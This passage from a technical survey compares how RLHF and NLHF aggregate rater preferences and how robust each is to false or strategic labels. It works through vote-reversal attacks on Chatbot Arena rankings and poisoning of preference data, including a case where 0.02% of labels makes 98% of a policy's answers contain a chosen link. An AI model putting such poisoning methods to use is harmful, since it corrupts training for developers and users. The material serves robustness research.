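Jamieson and colleagues conclude from their example that the Borda winner is more robust than the Condorcet winner to errors in the preference matrix, because the Condorcet winner is sensitive to win rates close to a half. *Adversarial Multi-dueling Bandits* (2024) repeats the claim. It holds in the example from Jamieson and colleagues and in the one with 100 raters, but not in general.

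Suppose w beats both x and y by a margin of 0.2, and x beats y by 0.5. The average win rates are 60% for w, 57.5% for x and 32.5% for y. Both rules choose w again, but x's large win over y brings it close to w in the Borda count. An attacker can now change the Borda winner by reversing just over 2.5% of the marks between w and x. To change the von Neumann winner, the attacker must reverse more than 10% of the marks on one of w's pairs.

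The attacker can also make x the Borda winner without changing any marks in w's contests, by reversing just over 5% of the marks between x and y in x's favour. The von Neumann winner doesn't depend on the contest between x and y as long as w beats both.

Neither rule is always more robust, because the von Neumann winner depends on the closest decisive contests, while Borda depends on averages over all contests. If the attacker adds whole raters, and x is again the closest rival under both rules, which rule is more robust depends on how g compares with d. Borda withstands more false raters when w's average lead over x in contests against third responses is larger than w's head-to-head margin over x.

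That condition often fails when the two best responses are similar. Jamieson and colleagues note that in elections a few top candidates often differ in only a few respects, while the remaining candidates lose to all of them. In one of their examples, the gap in average win rate between the top two options shrinks in proportion as the number of options grows. Suppose w beats x by 60% to 40% and the two do equally well against 98 other responses. The gap is then 0.2/99, so false raters can unseat w under Borda if they make up just over 0.2% of all raters, compared with nearly 17% under the von Neumann winner.

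### Changing who the raters are

An attacker may not need false marks, because the outcome also depends on how many raters come from each population. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* gives an example with three language models and two groups of users, one writing in English and one in Spanish. In the English group, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3. The Spanish group agrees, except that model 3 beats model 1. Every margin is 0.6.

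If the English group has a weight α in the pooled data, model 1 beats model 2 by 0.6 and model 2 beats model 3 by 0.6, whatever α is. Model 1's margin over model 3 is 0.6α − 0.6(1 − α), or 0.6(2α − 1). It is positive when α is above one half, and model 1 is then the Condorcet winner. When α is below one half, there is a cycle, and the probabilities of models 1, 2 and 3 are

1/(3 − 2α), (1 − 2α)/(3 − 2α) and 1/(3 − 2α).

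| Weight of the English group | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 100% | 0% | 0% | Model 1 |
| 49% | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% | Model 1 |
| 25% | 40% | 20% | 40% | Model 1 |
| 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% | Three-way tie |

As α falls below one half, the lottery jumps from choosing model 1 with certainty to an almost even split between models 1 and 3. It then changes gradually: lowering α from 49% to 25% shifts far more of the population than lowering it from 51% to 49%, but reduces model 1's probability by less than ten percentage points.

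The jump happens because the pooled preferences have more than one von Neumann winner when α is exactly one half. Models 1 and 3 tie, and any lottery qualifies if it gives model 1 at least half the probability and model 3 the rest. "Always model 1" and the even split are the two extremes. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) discusses upper hemi-continuity, the form of continuity that maximal lotteries satisfy. As preferences approach a limit, the lotteries can only approach lotteries that are von Neumann winners at that limit. The lottery can therefore jump only at preferences that have several von Neumann winners.

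Brandl and colleagues point out that the preference profiles with a single maximal lottery form an open and dense set. "Open" means that small enough changes to such a profile leave the lottery unique, so it moves without jumps. How small the changes must be depends on the profile. In the example with 100 raters, the lottery stops being unique once an attacker has reversed 1% of the marks on one pair.

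To exploit the jump, an attacker could recruit honest users from the group whose preferences suit the attacker. If 52% of the raters are English and 48% Spanish, adding slightly more than four Spanish raters for every hundred existing ones is enough to make Spanish raters the majority. None of the recruits has to lie, so a check for false marks would not detect the attack.

Borda keeps model 1 in first place for every α above zero, but its lead over model 2 is only 0.3α, so Borda is also fragile when the English group is very small. At α = 2%, the lead is 0.6 percentage points, and model 2 can win if about 0.6% of raters are false raters who rank it first and model 1 last. The same false raters would move each of the von Neumann winner's probabilities by less than one percentage point.

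Real groups of users disagree in this way. The same paper analyses 37,109 LMArena votes on 23 models. LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a website where users compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. Most of the votes were on English prompts, and the rest were on Polish, Russian and Chinese prompts. Users who wrote in English preferred Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while each of the other three groups preferred Gemini.

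That pair had only 86 votes, compared with an average of about 147 across all 253 pairs, so reversing one vote would change its margin by more than 0.02. In the pooled data, the maximal lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the lottery's win rate was about six percentage points lower on held-out votes than on the votes used to compute it. To reduce this sensitivity, the paper proposes robust lotteries, which guard against the worst plausible mix of users.

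### Random noise and chosen targets

Careless raters and determined attackers can corrupt the same number of marks with very different results. Suppose careless raters reverse each mark with the same probability r on every pair, where r is below one half. Each margin M then becomes (1 − 2r)M on average. Every margin shrinks by the same factor, so the von Neumann winner stays the same, even in a cycle. Borda also picks the same response, because the order of the average win rates doesn't change.

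Noise makes errors from small samples more likely. In the example with 100 raters, a developer who wants w's lead over x to be twice its standard error needs about 10,000 marks on that pair. Meeting the same standard for w's lead in the Borda count takes about 25 marks on each pair. If noise reverses 10% of the marks, the 0.02 margin between w and x shrinks to 0.016, and the developer needs about 15,600 marks on that pair.

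Simulated elections also suggest that a clear lead protects a Borda winner against random changes to the rankings. *On the Robustness of Winners* (2020) applied random swaps to rankings in elections with 10 candidates and 100 voters. Borda winners who led by more than 50 points, equivalent to a lead of 5.6 percentage points in average win rate, were very robust. Those who led by fewer than 10 points could be robust or very sensitive.

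*A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) compared several rules on synthetic elections and found that Copeland winners tended to be the most robust, followed by Borda winners. Like maximal lotteries, the Copeland rule elects a Condorcet winner when one exists, so the result suggests that such rules aren't always fragile. But it is only weak evidence about maximal lotteries, because a response that narrowly loses one contest may still have the best Copeland score, while the same loss can take away most of its probability in a maximal lottery.

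An attacker who can't choose which pairs to rate can still choose which response to mark as better. For both three-response examples, the table shows the fewest marks this attacker needs to stop w from winning, compared with an attacker who picks the pairs. Both attackers always mark x as better and w as worse. The table assumes 1,000 honest marks on each pair and a developer who calculates each pair's win rate separately.

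| Attack | Near-tie example, von Neumann winner | Near-tie example, Borda | Second example, von Neumann winner | Second example, Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse chosen marks | 11 | 236 | 101 | 26 |
| Add marks on chosen pairs | 21 | 646 | 201 | 44 |
| Add marks on random pairs (average) | 63 | 708 | 603 | 78 |

An attacker who can choose which pairs to label needs only a third as much corrupted data to change the von Neumann winner, because only one of the three pairs matters. With ten responses there are 45 pairs, so the attacker would need only 1/45 as much. Choosing pairs helps less in an attack on Borda, especially in the near-tie example, because every pair that includes w or x affects the gap. Assigning pairs at random therefore hinders an attack on the von Neumann winner more than one on Borda, although the von Neumann attack may still need less corrupted data.

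A targeted attack on a Borda-like method can require very few votes, as leaderboards show. Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to votes, much as RLHF fits rewards for responses. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the ranking. They estimated each vote's contribution to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores to confirm the result. In one Chatbot Arena dataset, removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed the top model.

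In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview, then ranked second, had lost to a model ranked below fortieth, so neither vote compared the top two models with each other. Removing a result that the fitted scores already predict changes those scores little, but a loss to a very weak opponent contradicts the prediction and lowers the losing model's score, an effect that resembles burying.

The ranking on MT-bench, a test with 80 carefully designed questions, was much more robust. Changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 expert votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert judges and the design of the questions explain the difference.

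In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) extended the method to reversed and added votes. On the same Chatbot Arena data, reversing three votes or adding nine changed the top model. On MT-bench, changing the top model took 46 reversals, half the number of deletions needed. Since both groups used approximate searches, smaller sets of votes may be enough to change the top model.

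They also found that reversing thirty deliberately chosen votes in the Chatbot Arena data changed the order of roughly 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models, while reversing thirty random votes barely changed the ranking. Larger amounts of random noise do have an effect; Huang and colleagues cite a test in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

Many of the leaderboard attacks that need the fewest votes only swap models whose scores the data barely distinguished. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the lower model to overtake by more than the statistical uncertainty in both scores, the attacks took 13 times as many votes on average. On the Chatbot Arena data, reversing 12 votes was still enough to make such a change at the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place.

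## How does training change a rater's influence?

The breakdown shares above assume that a developer knows the whole preference matrix and computes the winner exactly. In practice, developers keep the new policy close to the starting model, estimate the matrix from a limited sample of labels, and use one neural network for every prompt. The effect of staying close to the starting model is mathematically clear, but the effects of the other two practices are much less clear.

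### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

The starting model is known as the reference policy, written μ. Developers measure how far a policy p has moved from it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p(y) · log(p(y)/μ(y)) over all responses y, which is zero when the two policies are the same. RLHF maximises the expected reward minus b times this divergence, so b is the strength of the penalty. The best policy has an exact formula:

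p(y) is proportional to μ(y) · exp(r(y)/b).

Halpern and colleagues use the inverse of b, so in their formulas a larger number means a weaker penalty.

In NLHF, each player pays t times the divergence of his own policy from μ. Munos and others proved in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that this game has exactly one equilibrium. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, give a condition for it that amounts to

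p(y) is proportional to μ(y) · exp(R(y)/t),

where R(y) is the share of raters who would prefer y to a response drawn from p. Since p appears on both sides, a computer usually has to search for the solution. With two responses, however, p drops out.

Suppose the reference policy gives both responses a probability of one half, and a share P of the raters prefer the first. Let p now stand for the first response's probability in the trained policy. A response ties with itself, so the two win rates are

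- first response: p/2 + (1 − p)P
- second response: p(1 − P) + (1 − p)/2

Their difference is P − 1/2, whatever p is. The log-odds of the first response, log(p/(1 − p)), are therefore

(P − 1/2)/t under NLHF.

Under RLHF, the fitted rewards must satisfy σ(r₁ − r₂) = P, which means that r₁ − r₂ = log(P/(1 − P)). The log-odds are then

log(P/(1 − P))/b under RLHF.

The NLHF log-odds stay between −1/(2t) and 1/(2t) however the raters vote. The RLHF log-odds grow without limit as P approaches 1, and a few contrary labels can undo much of that growth. Suppose 99.9% of raters prefer the first response, and an attacker then adds contrary labels until the added labels make up 1% of the pool. P falls to about 0.989. The RLHF numerator drops by about a third, from 6.9 to 4.5, while the NLHF numerator drops from 0.499 to 0.489. A small change in P moves the RLHF numerator 1/(P(1 − P)) times as much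 as the NLHF one, which is 4 times as much at an even split and about 1,000 times as much at P = 0.999.

If the honest raters all agree, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite, and a single contrary label makes it finite. Developers usually stop training long before the gap gets very large. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a variant of RLHF that trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has less protection against very large gaps. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports a warning by Azar and others that the penalty can stop restraining DPO, which then produces a policy that always gives the same response.

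Azar and others proposed identity policy optimisation (IPO), which replaces the fitted reward in the exponent with the win rate against a fixed opponent. With two responses, IPO gives the same bounded formula as NLHF. Since a win rate against a fixed opponent is a weighted Borda count, the bound comes from using win rates directly and doesn't require a von Neumann winner.

### Why the two strengths can't be compared directly

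Setting both b and t to 0.1 applies penalties of different strength, because fitted rewards are log-odds, which can take any value, while win rates lie between 0 and 1. The table shows the probability of the first response when there are only two.

| Share preferring the first response | NLHF, t = 0.01 | NLHF, t = 0.1 | NLHF, t = 1 | RLHF, b = 0.1 | RLHF, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 73% | 52% | 50% | 60% | 51% |
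| 60% | over 99.9% | 73% | 52% | 98% | 60% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 98% | 60% | over 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 62% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

When b is 1, RLHF reproduces the raters' shares, as random dictatorship would with two responses.

Near an even split, log(P/(1 − P)) is about 4(P − 1/2), so setting b to 4t gives nearly the same policy under both methods in close contests. RLHF still favors the winner more strongly in lopsided contests, and no choice of b and t removes that difference.

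With t = 0.1 and b = 0.4, the attack on the 99.9% majority looks less alarming for RLHF than it does from the numerators alone. It makes the unpopular response about 400 times more likely, but this only raises its probability from about 3 in 100 million to 1 in 77,000. Under NLHF, the probability barely changes, from 0.68% to 0.75%, but it is far higher to begin with. Even if the vote were unanimous, it would not fall below 0.67% at this strength. If the unpopular response is dangerous, a developer might well prefer RLHF, even though it is more sensitive to contrary labels.

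The bound matters more when a developer combines rewards from separate groups. In *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, Vojnović (2026) studies institutions that can't share their raw data and instead adjust their policies to one another's. In one example, an institution with a quarter of the influence prefers answer A to answer B by a reward gap of 6, or a win rate of 99.8%. Two others share the remaining influence and prefer B by a gap of 1, or a win rate of 73%. If the procedure adds up the reward gaps, weighted by influence, A wins by 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 to 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. If it instead adds up how far each win rate exceeds one half, with the same weights, B wins by 0.75 × 0.23 = 0.17 to 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

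When rewards add up, the first institution wins with any reward gap above 3, which corresponds to 95% agreement among its raters. If their true agreement were 85%, the institution could win by exaggerating. When only win rates count, even 100% agreement wouldn't be enough for it to win.

### Smoother jumps, weaker majorities

With two responses, the exact von Neumann winner switches from one to the other as P passes one half. The penalty makes the switch gradual, so a change of one percentage point in P shifts the policy by at most 1/(4t) percentage points, or 2.5 points when t is 0.1. The penalty also reduces the change in the near-tie example with three responses, where reversing two marks in a hundred cut w's probability from 100% to 11%. With t = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the same reversal would cut it only from 55% to 51%.

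The penalty also has a drawback: w, the Condorcet winner, would be certain to win without it but now has a probability of only 55%. The rest goes to responses that a majority likes less than w.

A short argument limits how far the regularised policy can stray from the majority. At equilibrium, the policy can't lose to any opponent once both players have paid their penalties. Consider an opponent that always gives one kind of answer, worded as the reference policy would word it. If that kind makes up a share s of the reference policy's responses, the opponent pays t · log(1/s). Raters can therefore prefer its answers to the policy's at most

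1/2 + t · log(1/s)

of the time. Vojnović states a bound of this form for the response that the reference policy is least likely to give. For a kind of answer that appears once in a thousand responses, the limit is 57% when t is 0.01. When t is 0.1, the formula gives more than 100%, so there is no guarantee at all. Raters could unanimously prefer an unusual answer, and the policy might still rarely give it.

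Unlike RLHF, NLHF limits how much raters can raise an answer's odds, which also obstructs an attacker who wants to promote an unusual answer. If the reference policy doesn't treat two responses equally, its log-odds are added to the formulas above. With t = 0.1, unanimous support multiplies the odds by at most 148, so a slanted answer that starts at 1 in 10,000 would reach only about 1.5%.

There is no particular reason to think the reference policy is right, though. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that the penalty pulls the RLHF policy partway towards a pretrained model that hasn't been aligned with anyone's preferences. Anyone who influenced that model, perhaps by planting text on the web, keeps some of that influence after the raters have finished.

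Regularised NLHF keeps its theoretical advantage on one measure, distortion, which is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average welfare and what a policy achieves. Halpern and colleagues report that, at any penalty strength, NLHF has the best possible distortion guarantee when it is compared only with policies no further from the reference than its own. The theorem assumes that raters' choices follow their true rewards with Bradley–Terry noise, so it doesn't cover raters who lie.

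The penalty also makes RLHF's output change more gradually as group sizes change, which some comparisons leave out. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* describes three groups of raters, of nearly equal size, whose preferences form a cycle. Without the penalty, if one group is slightly smaller than the others, RLHF always gives one response, and if that group is slightly larger, RLHF always gives another. The NLHF equilibrium stays close to a third for each response in both cases. If the smaller group is one percentage point short of a third, RLHF with the penalty (b = 0.1) gives the three responses 37%, 33% and 30% of the time.

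### Strong penalties bring back the Borda count

When the penalty t is large, the policy stays near the reference policy μ, and R(y) is roughly y's win rate against μ. This win rate is the weighted Borda count that RLHF uses when its comparisons come from μ. In the colour example, blue is the Condorcet winner and red is the Borda winner. If μ is uniform, the most likely answer at the NLHF equilibrium is blue when t is below about 0.43 and red when t is above it. A developer who chooses NLHF to respect majorities can therefore lose that benefit by setting t too high.

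Burying doesn't become profitable again in the same way, because the policy no longer puts all its probability on one response. When t is about 1 or more, replacing the exponential with its linear approximation turns the equilibrium into a lottery. With probability 1 − 1/(2t), it outputs a response from the reference policy. Otherwise, it lets a randomly chosen rater pick between two responses from the reference policy, as in the randomised Borda rule. In the colour example with t = 1, this approximation is within one percentage point of the true equilibrium for every colour.

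Like that rule, the lottery is strategyproof, so a rater can gain little by lying when the penalty is this strong. But at t = 1, the raters have no effect on the lottery's result half the time, which few developers would accept.

At moderate strengths, a rater can gain from some false reports. When a rater swaps two neighbouring responses in their ranking, regularised NLHF usually also changes the probability of a third response. Gibbard's theorem shows that a strategyproof rule can't do this. The theorem doesn't give the size of the gain, which depends on t, the reference policy and the margins.

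### How NLHF learns the preference matrix

NLHF needs a preference model, a neural network that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts what share of people would prefer the first. Training adjusts the network to give a high probability to the choices raters made. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* suggests starting with a language model that can already compare two responses and then correcting it with human labels. Where raters have provided few labels, the predictions depend heavily on the original language model.

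The program then trains the policy. At each step, it samples one response from the current policy and one from an opponent, and uses the preference model's prediction as the reward. In the Nash-MD algorithm, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. In Nash-EMA, it approximates an average of earlier policies. Raters never see most of these pairs, so they influence the policy through the preference model's predictions.

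After T steps of Nash-MD, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy is provably at most 8/(t²(T + 1)). To guarantee a divergence of 0.1, a developer needs about 8,000 steps when t is 0.1 and 800,000 when t is 0.01. Getting close to the exact von Neumann winner, which requires a small t, is therefore slow by this guarantee. The proof covers policies that store a separate probability for every response, not neural networks. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), Munos and others also assume in their theory that the preference model is known. Ye and others analyse learning it from data, but only when the developer chooses from a finite set of candidate functions.

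Munos and others tested Nash-MD on summarising text. One version beat an RLHF model in about 60% of comparisons judged by another language model, PaLM 2 Large, but they warn that this can't establish which method is better. They didn't test false labels.

Horwitz and colleagues explain that later algorithms, including IPO-MD, MPO and EGPO, are designed to reach the same regularised equilibrium. If they reach it, the two-response formula applies to all of them, so a faster algorithm doesn't change how much raters can influence the final policy. A faster algorithm also can't correct errors in the preference model.

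Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) criticise NLHF in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* for treating estimated preferences as the truth. A policy can concentrate on responses whose lead is too small to distinguish from noise, a problem they call "fragile consensus". They propose a robust variant. Their criticism also applies to honest data, since a small sample can reverse a close majority.

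### Pairs that raters rarely compare

A hundred responses to one prompt form 4,950 pairs. If a developer collects 10,000 comparisons at random, each response appears in about 200 of them, but each pair appears in only about two. A reward model estimates a hundred scores from these comparisons, whereas a preference model that treats every pair separately estimates 4,950 win rates. If both honest labels on a pair agree, three false labels are enough to reverse the majority.

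In practice, a neural network also learns from similar pairs, so few predictions rest on just two labels. Munos and others note that a perfect preference model wouldn't depend on how the developer chose the pairs, because each entry is the share of people with that preference. A fitted reward does depend on the choice of pairs, as the share of green answers showed in the colour example. They add that with finite data, a preference model's accuracy depends on how many labels it has near the pair in question. They expect a preference model to depend less than a reward model on which policy produced the data, but their theorem about perfect models doesn't prove this for trained ones.

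An attacker who can see which responses the policy produces could look for pairs that affect the equilibrium and have few honest labels. These pairs may be hard to find because they change as the policy changes.

Reward models have a different weakness, which is that they infer missing comparisons from other pairs. Suppose raters have compared two good responses, i and j, only with a poor response, k. Response i beats k 99% of the time, and j beats k 98% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model calculates i's odds against j by dividing i's odds against k (99 to 1) by j's odds against k (49 to 1). This gives about 2 to 1, so the model predicts that 67% of raters prefer i to j.

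Now an attacker adds labels favouring k until they make up 1% of the i–k comparisons. Response i's win rate over k falls to 98.01%, and its predicted win rate over j falls from 67% to 50%, even though the attacker added no i–j labels. This is a form of burying, and it takes little data because i's win over k was almost unanimous.

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, compare two fitted models, one predicting that i beats k 99.99% of the time and the other 98.01%. Their formula then gives i a win rate over j of 99.5% in the first model (the paper prints 96%) and about 50% in the second. They prove that this sensitivity can grow without bound as win rates approach 0 or 1. The proof concerns the formula linking the win rates of the three pairs among i, j and k, and they didn't test it by attacking a trained language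 model.

More comparisons between i and j would reduce the problem, because the model would then have to fit them directly. But in a large pool of responses, raters will never compare most pairs.

### False labels that carry over to other prompts

The attacks described so far concern one prompt, but a developer wants the policy to behave well on prompts that no rater has seen. Halpern and colleagues explain that the learned preferences must generalize to new responses, new prompts and the wider population of users. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, identifies this generalization as one of RLHF's two main approximations, because the reward model has to score responses from the new policy that differ from those in its training data.

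Shared parameters also let false labels affect other prompts. Suppose a reward model adds the same bonus to every response that links to a certain website, whatever the prompt. Honest raters compare 20 pairs of otherwise equal responses, one with the link and one without, and choose the linked response 10 times, so the fitted bonus is zero. An attacker then adds 20 labels that favour the link. Linked responses have now won 30 of 40 comparisons, and the bonus rises to log 3, or about 1.1, on every prompt.

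With b = 0.1, this bonus multiplies the odds of a response containing the link by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. If one in a thousand of the reference policy's answers contained the link, 98% of the trained policy's answers would contain it. The attacker supplied 0.02% of the labels in a dataset of 100,000 comparisons.

If the preference model had learned the same 75% win rate, NLHF with t = 0.1 would multiply the odds by only 12 and put the link in about 1.2% of answers. Most of that difference comes from the penalty's strength, because RLHF with b = 0.4, the value that matches t = 0.1 for close contests, would multiply the odds by about 16 and put the link in 1.5% of answers.

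A real network has no separate bonus for one website. It may learn to favour the link only on certain topics, or it may learn more than the attacker intended and favour links in general. No theorem cited here predicts how far false labels will spread through a large language model. They probably spread furthest when they share an obvious feature that honest labels rarely cover, but this is a conjecture about how networks generalise. It applies to both reward models and preference models.

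Repeated training could make early false labels last longer. Munos and others describe a cycle in which the developer collects comparisons, trains the model and the policy, and then collects comparisons of the new policy's responses. They see an advantage in NLHF because it can keep and add to its preference model between rounds, while RLHF must refit its reward model. But the preference model also retains what it learned from false labels. If those labels have made a good response rare, the new policy will seldom produce it, and honest raters will have few chances to correct the mistake. The same can happen under RLHF if the developer reuses the old comparisons. Under either method, a stronger penalty helps because it keeps the response closer to its original frequency, which gives raters more chances to mark it as better.

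## What have simulations and attacks measured?

Proofs and worked examples show what liars can achieve under each rule, but not how often real preferences allow it. Kim and colleagues tested this by applying both rules to the same film rankings and letting groups of fans lie.

### The film experiment

The rankings came from 1,297 people and covered 20 films in MovieLens 1M, a public dataset of film ratings. In each of 50 runs, Kim and colleagues sampled 100,000 pairwise comparisons, or about 526 per pair of films, and computed the RLHF and NLHF policies. They grouped people by favourite film. One group at a time changed its rankings to make its favourite as likely as possible, while everyone else reported honestly. On average across the groups, lying raised the favourite's probability by 0.0611 under RLHF and 0.0124 under NLHF.

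RLHF without a penalty always outputs a single film, so a group's gain in any one run is either 0 or 1. If each of the 20 films is somebody's favourite, an average gain of 0.0611 means about 1.2 of the 20 groups could make their film win by lying. The NLHF average corresponds to a total gain of about 0.25 across the groups, which could be one group gaining 25 percentage points or several each gaining less.

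This is direct evidence that lying produced a larger gain under RLHF with these preferences, but the size of the difference is uncertain. In an earlier version of the paper, the gains were 0.0552 and 0.0166, a ratio of about three, compared with about five in the current version. All 50 runs also used the same people, so repeating the sampling reduces the error from drawing a limited number of comparisons but doesn't show how another population would behave.

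Film fans may be an easy population for NLHF. In the earlier version, the RLHF policy's film beat a randomly drawn film 78% of the time, and the NLHF policy did almost as well, which suggests that people broadly agreed about the best films. Raters who disagree about politics may produce closer contests, in which small groups can displace a von Neumann winner.

The average also gives every group the same weight, whether it has ten members or three hundred, so it doesn't show how many liars are needed to change the result. And it counts only changes in the probability of a group's favourite. By this measure, rater 4's lie in the five-rater cycle gained nothing, because it only moved probability from their last choice to their second. The measure also misses manipulation by fans of an unpopular film who bury the leading film under Borda to help their second choice.

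Neither the paper nor its appendices explain how the groups found their lies. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to rank 20 films, and members of a group can submit different rankings, so Kim and colleagues can't have tried every combination. Burying is easy to find and works well under Borda, but the best lie under the von Neumann winner can be much less obvious. An incomplete search would therefore probably underestimate the gains under NLHF more than those under RLHF.

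### Population-bounded manipulability

Kim and colleagues also compared the rules by a formal standard, which they call population-bounded manipulability. Suppose that a share s of the raters have the same favourite response, and that they may report any rankings they like. A rule meets the standard if the probability of their favourite can never exceed

c · s + (1 − c),

where c is a positive constant that is the same for all populations. If c is 1, a group can never get more than its share of the population, which is what random dictatorship guarantees. If c is 0.5, a group with 45% of the raters can get at most 72.5%. For any allowed value of c, a group can make its favourite certain only if it includes every rater.

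They proved that RLHF and NLHF both violate this standard, whatever the value of c. In their example for RLHF, scaled here to 100 raters, 30 rank a, b, c; 45 rank b, a, c; and 25 rank c, a, b. If everyone is honest, a wins under both rules. The 45 raters who prefer b can make it the Borda winner by falsely ranking a last.

The first two rows of the table show honest voting and this lie. The last row shows a more complicated lie by the same 45 raters, which works better under the von Neumann winner.

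| What the 45 raters report | Borda points for a, b, c | Borda winner | Von Neumann winner's probabilities for a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| All report b, a, c (honest) | 130, 120, 50 | a | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| All report b, c, a | 85, 120, 95 | b | 50%, 40%, 10% |
| 21 report b, c, a and 24 report c, b, a | 85, 96, 119 | c | 4%, 77%, 19% |

Simple burying gives b a 40% probability under the von Neumann winner, which is less than the group's share of the population. The more complicated lie raises that to 77%, but it requires 24 members to rank their favourite second. It works by shrinking b's margin over c to almost nothing, which lowers a's probability. Testing only burying would therefore overstate how well the von Neumann winner protects this population.

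The lie is also risky for the group. If 26 members rank c first instead of 24, c, the group's last choice, beats both rivals and wins with certainty. The group would need to know the other raters' votes almost exactly and coordinate its own. Under Borda, the whole group can submit the same ranking.

Kim and colleagues' example for NLHF favours Borda. With 600 raters, 206 rank a first, 194 rank b first and 200 rank c first, and each group splits evenly over the order of the other two responses. Response a beats b by 306 to 294 and c by 303 to 297, while c beats b by 303 to 297. Response a is therefore narrowly the Condorcet winner.

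Half of c's supporters honestly prefer a to b. If they report the opposite, b beats a by 394 to 206, which creates a cycle. The cycle formula then gives c a probability of 94%. A third of the raters can make their favourite almost certain to be chosen by lying about a single pair that doesn't include it. As the honest contests get closer to ties, c's probability approaches 100%.

Under Borda, the same group can't make response c win outright. Response c has 600 pairwise wins, and its supporters can't add more because they already rank it first. The other two responses share the remaining 1,200 wins, so at least one of them always has 600 or more, and the group can achieve a three-way tie at best. These examples show that neither rule is safer for every population, even when the liars care only about their favourite.

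One objection to the standard is that it conflicts with majority rule even when nobody lies. If 51% of the raters honestly prefer one of two responses, both rules choose that response with certainty, which violates the standard for every value of c. Any Condorcet-consistent rule must therefore fail the standard, even though a majority vote between two responses is strategyproof. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their aim differs from strategyproofness. They want to limit how far any group can become over-represented, whether or not its members have an incentive to lie.

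A developer who thinks a 51% majority should decide the answer can reasonably ignore this violation. Limiting the standard to groups with less than half the raters would remove that objection, but both rules would still fail the standard. In the examples, 45% of the raters can make their favourite certain under Borda, and a third can come as close to certainty as they like under the von Neumann winner. The standard therefore doesn't distinguish between the two rules, but the film experiment at least suggests that successful lies are less common under NLHF.

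### Neural networks that learn to lie

Voting theorists have more evidence about how easily a single voter can find a dishonest ranking that gets them a better outcome. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained over 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received its voter's valuation of each candidate and limited information about the other votes, then produced a ranking to submit. All the other voters were honest.

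Holliday and colleagues tested networks of 26 sizes and measured the difficulty of manipulation by the size needed to learn a profitable lie. They scored each network by its voter's average gain in expected utility, as a fraction of the difference in utility between the voter's best and worst candidates. They also calculated the gain of an ideal liar who knew every vote. The table covers five of the eight voting rules they tested.

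| Rule | How it picks a winner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | Most points | Highly manipulable, even with limited information |
| Black's | The Condorcet winner if there is one, otherwise the Borda winner | Also manipulable |
| Instant runoff | Repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places | Resistant to networks, but not to an ideal liar |
| Minimax | The candidate whose worst defeat is smallest | Among the two least manipulable overall |
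| Split Cycle | Ignores the weakest majority in every cycle, then picks any undefeated candidate | Among the two least manipulable overall |

The poor result for Borda fits the theory, since burying takes little information. Networks could learn to manipulate Borda at smaller sizes than they needed for Stable Voting, a refinement of Split Cycle.

Choosing the Condorcet winner whenever one exists isn't enough to prevent manipulation. Black's rule does this but uses the Borda count when there is a cycle, and Holliday and colleagues suggest that this is why it is easy to manipulate. A rule's method for handling cycles matters a lot because a liar can often create one.

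Holliday and colleagues didn't test maximal lotteries, the rule that selects the von Neumann winner. Minimax is probably the closest rule they tested. It picks the response whose worst margin is best, and the von Neumann winner is the mixture of responses whose worst expected margin is best. The two rules also agree whenever there is a Condorcet winner. These similarities give some reason to expect the von Neumann winner to be harder to manipulate than Borda.

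The two rules behave differently in a cycle, though. In the five-rater example, honest reports leave a and b tied under Minimax, and a coin flip decides between them. Rater 4, who ranks b, c, a, gained under the von Neumann winner by reporting c, a, b. Under Minimax, the same lie leaves a tied with c instead of b, so rater 4 swaps an even chance of their favourite for an even chance of their second choice. A network trained against one rule could therefore learn lies that backfire under the other.

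The results also depended on how the researchers generated preferences. In one model, voters and candidates were points on a plane, and voters preferred candidates closer to them. With these preferences, no network learned to profit from lying under Minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson's rule, which repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores. When each voter valued the candidates independently at random, large enough networks learned to manipulate all eight rules. Real raters probably fall in between, since they agree about factual errors but may disagree about tone or politics.

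The networks needed to know only which candidate won each pairwise contest to manipulate every rule with these random preferences. Also knowing the margins helped substantially only against Borda and Black's rule. The von Neumann winner depends on the size of each margin, so knowing the margins might help a liar there too, but this is a guess.

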